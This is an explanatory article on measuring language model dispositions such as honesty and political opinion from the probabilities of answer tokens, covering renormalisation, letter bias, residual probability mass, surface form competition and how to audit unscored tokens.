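# Measuring model dispositions from answer-token probabilities

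## How is a disposition read from answer-token probabilities?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and before each piece it computes a probability for everything it could write next. Researchers who want to know whether a model tends to be honest, or whose political opinions its answers resemble, often use those probabilities without having the model write an answer. They pose a multiple-choice question, look up the probability of each permitted answer letter, and turn these probabilities into a score. They hope the score measures a disposition, which is a tendency to act or answer in a certain way across situations, such as telling the truth even when doing so puts the model at a disadvantage.

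The method takes little compute, is easy to automate, and has been widely used since 2023. Its weakness is that the score uses only the probabilities of a few answer letters and ignores the many thousands of other tokens the model could produce at that position.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word is usually a single token, a rare one splits into several, and single letters and punctuation marks have their own tokens. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use, which in current models has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries.

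For any stretch of text, the model computes one number per vocabulary entry. This number, the logit, can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add to 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

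The complete list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. An answer-token evaluation uses a single forward pass and reads the probabilities without drawing a token.

### One measurement, step by step

In an invented example, a customer has overpaid a shopkeeper by 40 dollars without noticing, and the model is asked whether the shopkeeper should A) point out the mistake or B) keep quiet. The evaluator decides in advance that A counts as honest and B as deceptive, but the model sees only the letters and the text beside them. A and B are the option set, the answers that the evaluation permits and scores. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses items of this form, with what a model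 recommends to somebody else serving as a proxy for deception by the model itself.

The evaluator then renders the item as a chat prompt. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers for the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn. Software wraps the item in these markers and ends the prompt right after the one that opens the assistant's turn. The evaluator reads the option probabilities at the scored position, which is where the first token of the reply would go. Some evaluators add an answer stem, a few opening words of a reply that a letter should follow, and read the probabilities at the end of the stem instead.

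Suppose the forward pass gives P(A) = 0.12 and P(B) = 0.03. These sum to 0.15, the option mass. The other 0.85, the residual mass, is on the rest of the vocabulary. The evaluator discards the residual mass and divides each option's probability by the option mass. A's renormalised share is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80 and B's is 0.20, so the evaluator records the item as 80% honest.

Nothing in the figure 0.80 shows that the evaluator ignored 85% of the probability. The algebra explains why. Dividing by the option mass cancels the softmax's sum over the vocabulary, and what remains is

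$$\text{share of A} = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

The share depends on the gap between the two logits and on nothing else. In the invented item the gap is ln 4, about 1.39, and any item with that gap gets the same score:

| P(A) | P(B) | Residual mass | Option mass | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
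| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the two letters hold 0.05% of the probability. Whether this is a problem depends on which tokens hold the rest and whether replies starting with them would have been honest or deceptive.

Models also favour certain letters and positions whatever the options say, so a careful evaluator repeats the item with the options swapped. Suppose that with "keep quiet" now under A, the model gives P(A) = 0.08 and P(B) = 0.12. The honest share is 0.60 in this order and 0.70 averaged over both orders. The letter A's share was 0.80 in the first order and 0.40 in the second, for an average of 0.60. This is 0.10 higher than the 0.50 expected from a model with no letter preference. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this excess A-bias.

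Averaging over answer orders can change a result completely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models and found a substantial bias toward answer A in every one. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reversing the two answers to the question about sex changed which sex appeared over-represented in the "population" the model seemed to describe. Once they averaged over orders, base models (those with no training beyond predicting text) gave answers close to uniform on most questions, so much of the apparent difference between models had come from letter bias. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of options, and six options already have 720. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore stopped at 5,000 orders for the longest questions, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Yuan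 and colleagues draw the order at random instead, which requires fewer runs and evens out letter bias over a large set of items but leaves it in any single item.

The final step averages over items:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{s}_i$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the honest share on item *i*, averaged over option orders, and *N* is the number of items. Some evaluators count instead the items on which the honest option came out ahead. The two summaries can differ a good deal: honest shares of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.70, but the honest option wins all three items. In both summaries each item has equal weight, so an item from the bottom row of the table counts as much as one from the top.

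### From model-written tests to opinion surveys

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early and influential use of the approach. Language models wrote its test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place it among the studies that look at a model's most likely response. Under this method, the model's answer to the invented item counts as honest, because the honest answer has the higher probability (0.12 against 0.03). The model's overall score is the proportion of items on which it shows the behaviour being tested.

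Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the probabilities of all the answer options. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they read the log probability the model gave each answer letter as the next token. They converted these to probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, leaving out the "Refused" option, which they compared separately. They treated the result as the model's opinion distribution and compared it with the answers of the US public or of one of 60 demographic groups.

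For the comparison they needed a measure that respects the order of the answers, and they chose the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. With *N* answers, a model's alignment on one question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

where *W* is the distance. Imagine a four-point scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all" on which every respondent chose "A great deal". A model with its entire share on the neighbouring answer is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model with everything on "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. Santurkar and colleagues averaged such figures over all questions. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, the average was 0.711 against very liberal respondents and 0.661 against very conservative ones.

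Three months later the same idea went international. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and put them to one model made by Anthropic. Their prompt closed with an answer stem ending in "my answer would be (", so that a letter should come next. They recorded the model's probabilities over the options and compared them with each country's answers by 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To find this distance for two distributions *P* and *Q*, one forms their midpoint *M* and computes

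$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. With logarithms to base 2 the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It ignores the order of the answers, so both of the imaginary models on the four-point scale would score 0.

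Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of American respondents and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose. Durmus and colleagues point out that training on human feedback tends to make a model concentrate its probability on one option. The 1.35% may therefore not reflect the strength of an opinion.

Both survey measures compare distributions that add up to 1. The options' probabilities do so only after renormalisation, which removes the residual mass from both measures. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their normalised figures were "meaningful and not just noise" by adding up the probability on the answer choices other than refusal. The average was at least 30% for each model, and notably higher for models tuned on human feedback. An average of 30% is a lenient standard because it leaves 70% of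 the probability on refusal and on tokens outside the option set, and because it can hide individual questions where the options have almost no probability.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues soon called the OpinionQA procedure the de facto standard for surveying language models, and it is still used. Yuan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Harvard, apply it to honesty and call it "token-forcing". *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how accurately nine models reproduce the survey answers of people in 59 countries.

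A variant appears in Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models represent moral judgments internally. The option set there contains no letters. It has four tokens for approval ("Acceptable" and "Yes", each with and without a capital) and four for disapproval, and the score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities:

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{approve}}}{P_{\text{disapprove}}}$$

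Here $P_{\text{approve}}$ is the summed probability of the four approving tokens and $P_{\text{disapprove}}$ that of the other four. Shi takes the probabilities from the softmax over the full vocabulary, but the vocabulary-wide sum cancels in the ratio, as it does in the renormalised share, so the other tokens do not affect the log-odds. Shi prefers the logarithmic scale because the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark examples, too low for shifts in it to be visible, and describes the outputs as nearly binary. The log-odds cannot show whether a low probability for "Acceptable" means that "Unacceptable" took the rest, which would fit that description, or that most of the probability went to tokens outside the eight.

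### Why researchers choose it

The plainest reason to read answer-token probabilities rather than sample written answers is that it takes less compute. Jian and colleagues simulate 2,420 population groups on 160 questions, which makes some 387,000 prompts for each model in each experimental setting. One forward pass per prompt is manageable, but sampling 100 written answers to each would mean generating nearly 39 million replies.

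Reading the probabilities also removes sampling noise. If a model would choose the honest letter 80% of the time, an estimate from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of 0.04, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 samples. The forward pass gives the probability directly. Jian and colleagues tested this method on four models by also sampling 100 completions per prompt. The two sets of distributions had a mean similarity of 0.980, where 1 means identical. Their prompts included three worked examples of single-letter answers, so they tested the method under the conditions most favourable to it, and they limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options.

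Reading probabilities on answer letters also avoids the need to interpret prose. A written reply may recommend honesty with conditions, or argue both sides without choosing one, and somebody has to decide how to classify it. Durmus and colleagues use surveys partly because multiple-choice responses allow objective scoring in a way that open-ended ones do not.

The score is also graded. Yuan and colleagues attach a loss to honesty in each dilemma, such as a missed pay rise of between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars. As the loss grows, a model's honest share might fall from 0.95 to 0.70. Recording only the more likely option would show no change, because honesty is still more likely at 0.70.

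### What access it needs

The evaluator needs the probabilities behind a model's answer, but an ordinary chat window shows only the finished text. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can read every logit at every position. This is one reason open-weight models dominate the recent studies. Shi tested only open-weight models, as did Jian and colleagues, and most of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested are also open-weight.

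When a model runs on its developer's servers, the programming interface usually returns a short list of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. Santurkar and colleagues could obtain 100 tokens from OpenAI and 10 from AI21 Labs, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could obtain only five from OpenAI. A common limit now is 20. If an answer option is not on the list, the evaluator has to estimate its probability.

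Many newer hosted models return no list of token probabilities, or return one only under certain settings. The main obstacle is reasoning models, which produce working before they reply. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, none of the company's reasoning models had offered log probabilities since o1-preview. Later versions relaxed this restriction. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user reported getting log probabilities with the reasoning effort set to "none", but the list came back empty whenever the request also required the reply to follow a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion that ran until March 2026, a user reported that requests for the top 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off but failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

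*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A later post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash don't return them on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, describes a newer Google interface that has no settings for log probabilities.

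These are users' reports about particular versions, and providers can add or withdraw the feature, so the only reliable way to check a given model is to send a test request. Where the feature works only with reasoning off, the score describes how the model answers without reasoning. Many people use such models with reasoning on, and Yuan and colleagues found that models chose the honest option more often after reasoning.

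## Which tokens take the probability that the options do not?

In the shopkeeper item, the residual mass is 0.85. Each of its tokens starts a reply other than a bare "A" or "B". Many of these replies still choose an option, others choose neither, and others begin with text that comes before any answer.

| What takes the probability | Example reply | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or spacing variant | "a", or "A" with a space in front | Hides an answer |
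| Synonym | "Point out the mistake." | Hides an answer |
| Preamble | "Sure! My answer is B." | Hides an answer a few tokens further on |
| Refusal or hedge | "It depends on the shop." | Declines to answer |
| Written reasoning | "Let's weigh both sides. The customer..." | The evaluator read the wrong position |
| Template whitespace | A line break, then "A" | The evaluator read the wrong position |
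| Answer to another question | "No, you gave me 40 dollars too much." | The evaluator read the wrong position |

The last example supposes that the prompt also quotes the customer asking, "Did I give you the right amount?"

### Answers in another form

Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, and for "yes" and "Yes". An evaluator who scores only one token of such a pair leaves the other's probability in the residual mass, although both give the same answer. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements. Where they had access to token probabilities, they renormalised over "yes" and "no" alone, which, taken literally, excludes "Yes" as well as refusals.

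Almost all the probability can go to a different spelling of the same options. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, put 240 reading-comprehension questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and scored the letters A to D with and without a leading space. The median option mass was below $10^{-11}$ with the space and almost exactly 1 without it. Both versions picked the same letter on 96% of the questions, so the spelling that caused the tiny option mass rarely changed the choice.

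The usual remedy is to add the probabilities of the variants. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random number and computed the probability of each permitted number by summing over its spellings with and without a leading space. Ansari warns that scoring only one spelling gives "a plausible but wrong answer" and that nothing in the output reveals the error. Even the sum is a lower bound, because a model can also write 17 as "1" followed by "7", even when the vocabulary has a single token for 17.

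Synonyms are harder to collect because they can begin with different tokens. A model can choose A by writing "Point out the mistake", "Tell her" or "Be honest", and the probability of A is split among these phrases. Researchers call this surface form competition. Adding up the probabilities of a short list of words, as Shi does, recovers some of the probability but cannot cover every phrase a model might use.

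Some of the probability goes to tokens that begin a preamble to the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave survey questions to six chat models, and one version of the prompt told the models to give only a single letter. One reply still opened with "Sure!" and gave its answer, "C. Above average", at the end of the sentence. "Sure" fits every option equally well, so its probability includes replies that go on to choose an option but doesn't show which option they choose.

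Models differ widely in how often their most probable first token is an answer letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked the most probable token in the whole vocabulary on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. It was a valid answer letter for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining questions include every cause of a missing letter, not just preambles.

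### Refusals and hedges

Some of the remaining probability goes to tokens that begin replies in which the model chooses no option. When Wang and colleagues asked for an opinion of the European Union, one model replied that it had no personal opinions and offered to find information instead. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of the survey questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused fewer than 10%. Other replies hedge. When asked how other countries see the United States, a model named two neighbouring options and explained why it was difficult to settle on one.

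On the shopkeeper item, the probability that is not on A or B includes replies such as "I can't advise on this" and "It depends on the shop." A refusal can be interpreted as a missing answer or as an answer in its own right, but an audit can record it as choosing neither A nor B.

### Signs that the evaluator read the wrong position

Reasoning models often begin with a special token that opens a reasoning block. For Qwen3-0.6B with its default chat template, Ansari found that this token had a probability of 0.99965, while the permitted numbers had a combined probability of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. The model answers only after reasoning, and the answer may depend on that reasoning. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template and measured the model with reasoning off, noting that the results may not carry over to the default mode. The alternative is to let the model reason and then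 read the letter probabilities, as Yuan and colleagues did in half of their comparison. Ordinary chat models can also start reasoning without a special token, and their first word may then be "Let's" or "The".

Some chat templates end without the space or line break that the model puts before its answer, so the scored position goes to whitespace instead of an option. On 64 prompts with numerical options, Guo and colleagues found that falcon-7b-instruct's most probable token was a space 35 times and a line break the other 29. When they added one space to the end of the prompt, the most probable token was the first digit of a permitted number on 63 of the 64.

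The space has to go in the prompt, not in the options. In a separate test with the options 1 to 5, Guo and colleagues put a space in front of each option, and Qwen3-4B's option mass rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so the first token no longer distinguished them. Scoring "(A)" and "(B)" with a leading space causes the same problem, since they shared their first token in all 11 models whose tokenisation Guo and colleagues checked.

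The remaining case arises when a prompt contains two questions. In the main experiment of Guo and colleagues, models answered a multiple-choice question quoted in the prompt before the question the evaluator had asked. An answer letter is then a valid response to the quoted question, which the evaluator did not mean to score.

### When an option token does not mean the option

The opposite mistake is to count an option token that does not express the option, such as "A" used as an English article. In the same experiment, "A" was Llama-3-8B-Instruct's most probable token on 49 of 64 prompts, and every time it began a phrase such as "A clever question!" The article was not scored because the permitted answers were numbers, but in an A/B evaluation it would have counted as a choice of A.

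Swapping the options does not remove this error. Suppose that the honest letter has probability *h* when the model means it as an answer, the deceptive letter has *d*, and the article "A" has *a*, whichever option comes first. The average honest share over both orders is then

$$\frac{h + a/2}{h + d + a}$$

The article pulls the score towards one half, and a model that clearly prefers honesty looks less decided than it is.

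Cappelletti and colleagues call such cases first-token misinterpretation, with the example "A possible answer could be C". They detect these cases by counting the different tokens that follow a valid first letter and dividing by how often a valid letter comes first. A letter given as an answer is usually followed by a full stop, a bracket or the end of the reply, while a letter that opens a sentence can be followed by almost anything. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the figure was 4.38, and it fell to 0.05 when they began the reply with an answer stem. A high figure is only a warning sign, since a model may give A as its answer and then explain the choice in many ways.

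Ansari had to solve a related problem, because "1" may be the whole answer or the start of "17". Ansari multiplied the probability of "1" by the probability that the model stops there. An evaluator can treat "A" similarly, but has to accept a bracket or full stop after it as well as the end of the reply, since "A) Point out the mistake" is a real choice. A reply may also mention an option's letter without choosing that option. One reply recorded by Guo and colleagues opened by stating that D was not true.

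The opening word of a yes-or-no reply can also misrepresent the model's judgment, especially after a negative question. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models in six languages for moral judgments of short stories. They classified each reply twice, once with a fixed rule applied to the opening word and once with another model that judged the whole sentence. For replies that had to begin with yes or no, the two readings disagreed 3.3% of the time after a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of the time after a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Speakers of different languages answer negative questions differently, and a "yes" can mean either that what Finn did was wrong or that it wasn't. A closer check of the conflicting replies found the whole-sentence reading correct in 93–96% of the negative cases but in only about half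 of the plain ones, so some of the 3.3% came from the judging model's errors.

### Auditing the residual mass

A list of probable first tokens is a useful start, but it often cannot show which class a token belongs to. "I" may begin "I would tell her" or "I can't help". Among the replies that Wang and colleagues collected, one began with "I" and went on to select option B by its letter, while another began with "I" and disclaimed all opinions. "It" may begin "It depends" or "It's best to keep quiet". The evaluator therefore has to see how the replies continue:

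1. List the most probable tokens outside the option set until they cover nearly all of the residual mass.
2. Add each token to the end of the prompt and have the model finish the reply, many times over.
3. Classify each finished reply as choosing A, choosing B or giving no answer.
4. Multiply each token's probability by the fraction of its replies in each class, and add up the results for each class.

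In symbols, the probability of class *c* within the residual mass is

$$m_c = \sum_t p_t \, f_{c \mid t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of first token *t* and $f_{c \mid t}$ is the fraction of replies beginning with *t* that fall in class *c*.

If whitespace or a reasoning marker tops the list, the evaluator should correct the scored position and start again. Continuing past a reasoning marker would measure the model's answer after reasoning, which may differ from its immediate answer. The evaluator should also sample continuations of replies that begin with "A" or "B" to find out how often those letters mean the options.

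Hosted models return only a short list of tokens, which limits the first step. The evaluator should keep the probability outside that list in a separate unclassified category. Jian and colleagues instead divide the probability outside the top 20 equally among any answer letters missing from the list, subject to a cap. Their rule gives every option a value, but it treats unexamined probability as if it belonged to the options. If a service returns no probabilities, the evaluator can sample whole replies and classify those, but this adds sampling noise.

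For the second step, the evaluator should sample continuations from the model's distribution, because using only the most likely continuation would assign all of the probability of "I" to one class. The replies must also be long enough to reach an answer. Guo and colleagues stopped theirs after 16 tokens, when only 27 of Phi-3-mini's 64 replies contained a permitted number, and they treat that count as a lower bound.

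Classification needs a check against human labels. Wang and colleagues searched the replies for a capital letter followed by a full stop, which gave the right class only 55% of the time. A small language model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies reached 99%, and one trained on 80 reached 96%. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules, which matched the majority label of three people on 92 of 100 replies. In seven of the eight mismatches, the rules classified a reply as general prose when the people saw an answer in it. Such errors would make an audit overstate the share of non-answers.

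Suppose that, in the shopkeeper item, five tokens hold all of the 0.85, and the evaluator samples 20 replies from each. Of the 20 that begin with "I", six choose A, two choose B and twelve decline. "I" has a probability of 0.40, so it contributes 0.40 × 6/20 = 0.12 to A, 0.04 to B and 0.24 to declining. The other tokens work the same way:

| First token | Probability | Chooses A | Chooses B | Declines |
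|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| It | 0.20 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| My | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Point | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | 0.04 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.340 |

Replies that choose an option but begin with a token outside the option set are split evenly between A and B, although A is four times as likely as B among the scored letters. If every reply that begins with a scored letter chooses that option, the model chooses A with probability 0.12 + 0.255 = 0.375, chooses B with probability 0.03 + 0.255 = 0.285, and declines with probability 0.34. A's share of the replies that choose an option is then 0.375 / 0.66, or 0.57, compared with a renormalised share of 0.80.

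Twenty replies per token are too few for a precise result. The 0.12 that "I" contributes to A has a standard error of about 0.04, which 200 replies would reduce to 0.013. Even a large error in how the replies for "Point" and "Keep" divide would move the totals by only a few hundredths, so most of the sampling should go to the tokens with the most probability.

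## Does surface form competition change the measured answer?

In the shopkeeper item, an evaluator who scores only "A" and "B" misses replies that choose an option in words, beginning with "Point" or "Keep". Researchers first studied this loss in tests of knowledge, where they can use an answer key to check whether competition between wordings turned right answers into wrong ones and whether a correction restores the right answers. The two main papers, from 2021 and 2023, used models that are now obsolete, but the papers' definitions and algebra apply to any model.

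### The hypothesis

Holtzman, West and colleagues argued in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that competition between wordings makes language models look less capable than they are. In their main example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle", but the prompt does not list them. The evaluator places each option after the question in turn, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and takes the option with the highest product as the model's answer.

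A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are good answers and more common phrases than "Whirlpool bath" but aren't on the list. If "Whirlpool bath" then gets less probability than "Puddle", the evaluator marks the model wrong. Holtzman and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-3. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

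*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary model that has a vocabulary of three words. Asked "Who barks?", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. The only answer options are "dog" and "cat", so the evaluator records "cat", even though words for a dog have a combined probability of 0.6.

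### Dividing by a prior

Holtzman and colleagues proposed to score an option by how much the question raises its probability. For a question *x* and an option *y*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the question and the option. Since $P(x)$ is the same for every option, ranking the options by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. This ranking compares the probability of the same string, the question, across all options, so an option no longer scores lower just because its wording is rare.

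The difficulty is $P(y)$, the probability of the option with no context at all. Language models estimate it badly, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates "vary wildly". They replaced it with the option's probability after a short task prompt *d*, which for the bath question was "? the answer is:". The score became

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.002 after the question and "Puddle" has 0.006. After the task prompt alone, their probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.0003. The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely and "Puddle" only 20 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher corrected score.

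No step in this calculation measures how much probability "Bathtub" took. To see when the correction works anyway, let *Y* stand for all the wordings of an option's meaning. Let $f_x$ be the listed wording's fraction of their total probability after the question, and $f_d$ its fraction after the task prompt. Then

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)} = \frac{f_x}{f_d} \cdot \frac{P(Y \mid x)}{P(Y \mid d)}$$

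If the two fractions are equal, they cancel and the competition disappears from the score; otherwise, some of it remains. In the barking example, if the model gave "dog" and "cat" equal probability after the task prompt, the corrected answer would still be "cat". Even when the fractions cancel, the score measures how much the probability of the meaning rises, not $P(Y \mid x)$ itself.

### The first results and the COPA Flipped control

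Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 test sets drawn from 13 datasets, using four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. Depending on the model, the PMI correction was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets. The gains varied widely, and on some tests the correction did harm. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the largest GPT-3 on five of them:

| Test | Uncorrected probability | Average log probability per token | PMI correction |
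|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Both failures may occur because dividing by the prior discards an option's probability without the question, which is itself a clue to the right answer. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, and wrong endings in HellaSwag are often strange sentences even on their own.

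Higher accuracy alone does not show that the correction works by removing competition, so Holtzman and colleagues built a control called COPA Flipped. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, for instance whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". COPA Flipped puts each option in the prompt instead, as "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each. Because only that string is scored, the wordings of the options cannot compete for probability. The effect on single items can be large. In the original format, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" a log probability of about -20 and "it was 3 AM" about -16, which makes the first some 55 times less likely. In the flipped format, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about -12 after either time.

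All the scoring rules that use the question gave identical accuracies on COPA Flipped, and Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason the uncorrected rules did worse on the original. But the accuracies had to be identical, because dividing the same continuation's probability by the same prior cannot change which context gives it the higher score. Comparing uncorrected scoring on the two versions is informative, but the evidence for their conclusion is weak. Flipping raised accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Average uncorrected accuracy was 71.9% on COPA and 72.7% on COPA Flipped, while the PMI correction reached 74.8% on COPA, so removing the competition recovered less than a third of the correction's advantage. Holtzman and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the less natural phrasing of the flipped items.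 They may be right, but this control cannot separate the effect of phrasing from that of competition.

### When competition cannot change the top answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that nobody had measured competition directly. They defined it as the probability that an option's other wordings take, summed over the options:

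$$\text{competition} = \sum_{y} \big( P(Y \mid x) - P(y \mid x) \big)$$

Computing the amount of surface form competition requires a list of every wording of every option, which is rarely possible. But an evaluator can compute an upper limit from the option probabilities alone. The other wordings are all outside the option set, so their total probability is at most one minus the option mass.

A condition for the top answer follows. Call the probabilities of the two leading options $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the residual mass *R*. The worst case for the leader is that all of *R* belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. The leader keeps its place even then if $p_2 + R < p_1$, or

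$$R < p_1 - p_2$$

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The option mass is therefore 0.90, and the residual mass is 0.10, which is less than the 0.20 gap between the two answers. Even if all the residual mass went to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would rise only to 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

With only two options, the condition reduces to $p_1 > 1/2$, because $p_1$, $p_2$ and *R* add up to 1. The shopkeeper item fails it, since A has only 0.12. When an item fails, the option probabilities can't rule out that competition changed the answer. In the audit of the shopkeeper item, A stayed ahead after the evaluator had classified every reply. The barking example also fails, with a residual mass of 0.3 and a gap of 0.1, and there the top answer does change.

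The condition protects against everything in the residual mass, including answers that follow a preamble, but not against option tokens used with another meaning, such as "A" as an article.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use a related rule in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They fine-tune several variants of a model and accept an answer only if its lowest probability under any variant exceeds every alternative's highest probability. For open-ended questions, they group completions by meaning and add the total probability of all completions the search did not generate to the upper limit on each meaning's probability. With a single variant, this is the condition of Wiegreffe and colleagues applied to meanings instead of strings.

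### Option mass and accuracy

Wiegreffe and colleagues then asked whether raising the option mass, and so limiting competition, makes models more accurate. They tested three base models (OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3) and three models further trained to follow instructions. The questions came from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. One prompt format gave only the question, and another also listed the options as text. In the third, they listed the options with letters and scored the letters. Each prompt contained zero, one, two, four or eight worked examples.

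Showing the options greatly increased the option mass. The table gives MMLU results with one worked example for the base model OPT 30B and for text-davinci-003, the strongest model in the study. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Prompt | Mean option mass | Questions where competition cannot matter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Question only | 3% | 1% | 34% |
| OPT 30B | Options as text | 71% | 38% | 31% |
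| OPT 30B | Options with letters | 98% | 78% | 27% |
| text-davinci-003 | Question only | 5% | 4% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | Options as text | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | Options with letters | 99.9% | 100% | 65% |

As option mass rose, OPT 30B's accuracy fell almost to chance, while text-davinci-003's improved. The rank correlation between mean option mass and accuracy, calculated across prompts for each model and dataset, ranged from -0.91 (OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA) to 1.00 (FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, on all three datasets). For the largest GPT-3 base model, the correlation was -0.62 on CommonsenseQA and 0.78 on OpenBookQA.

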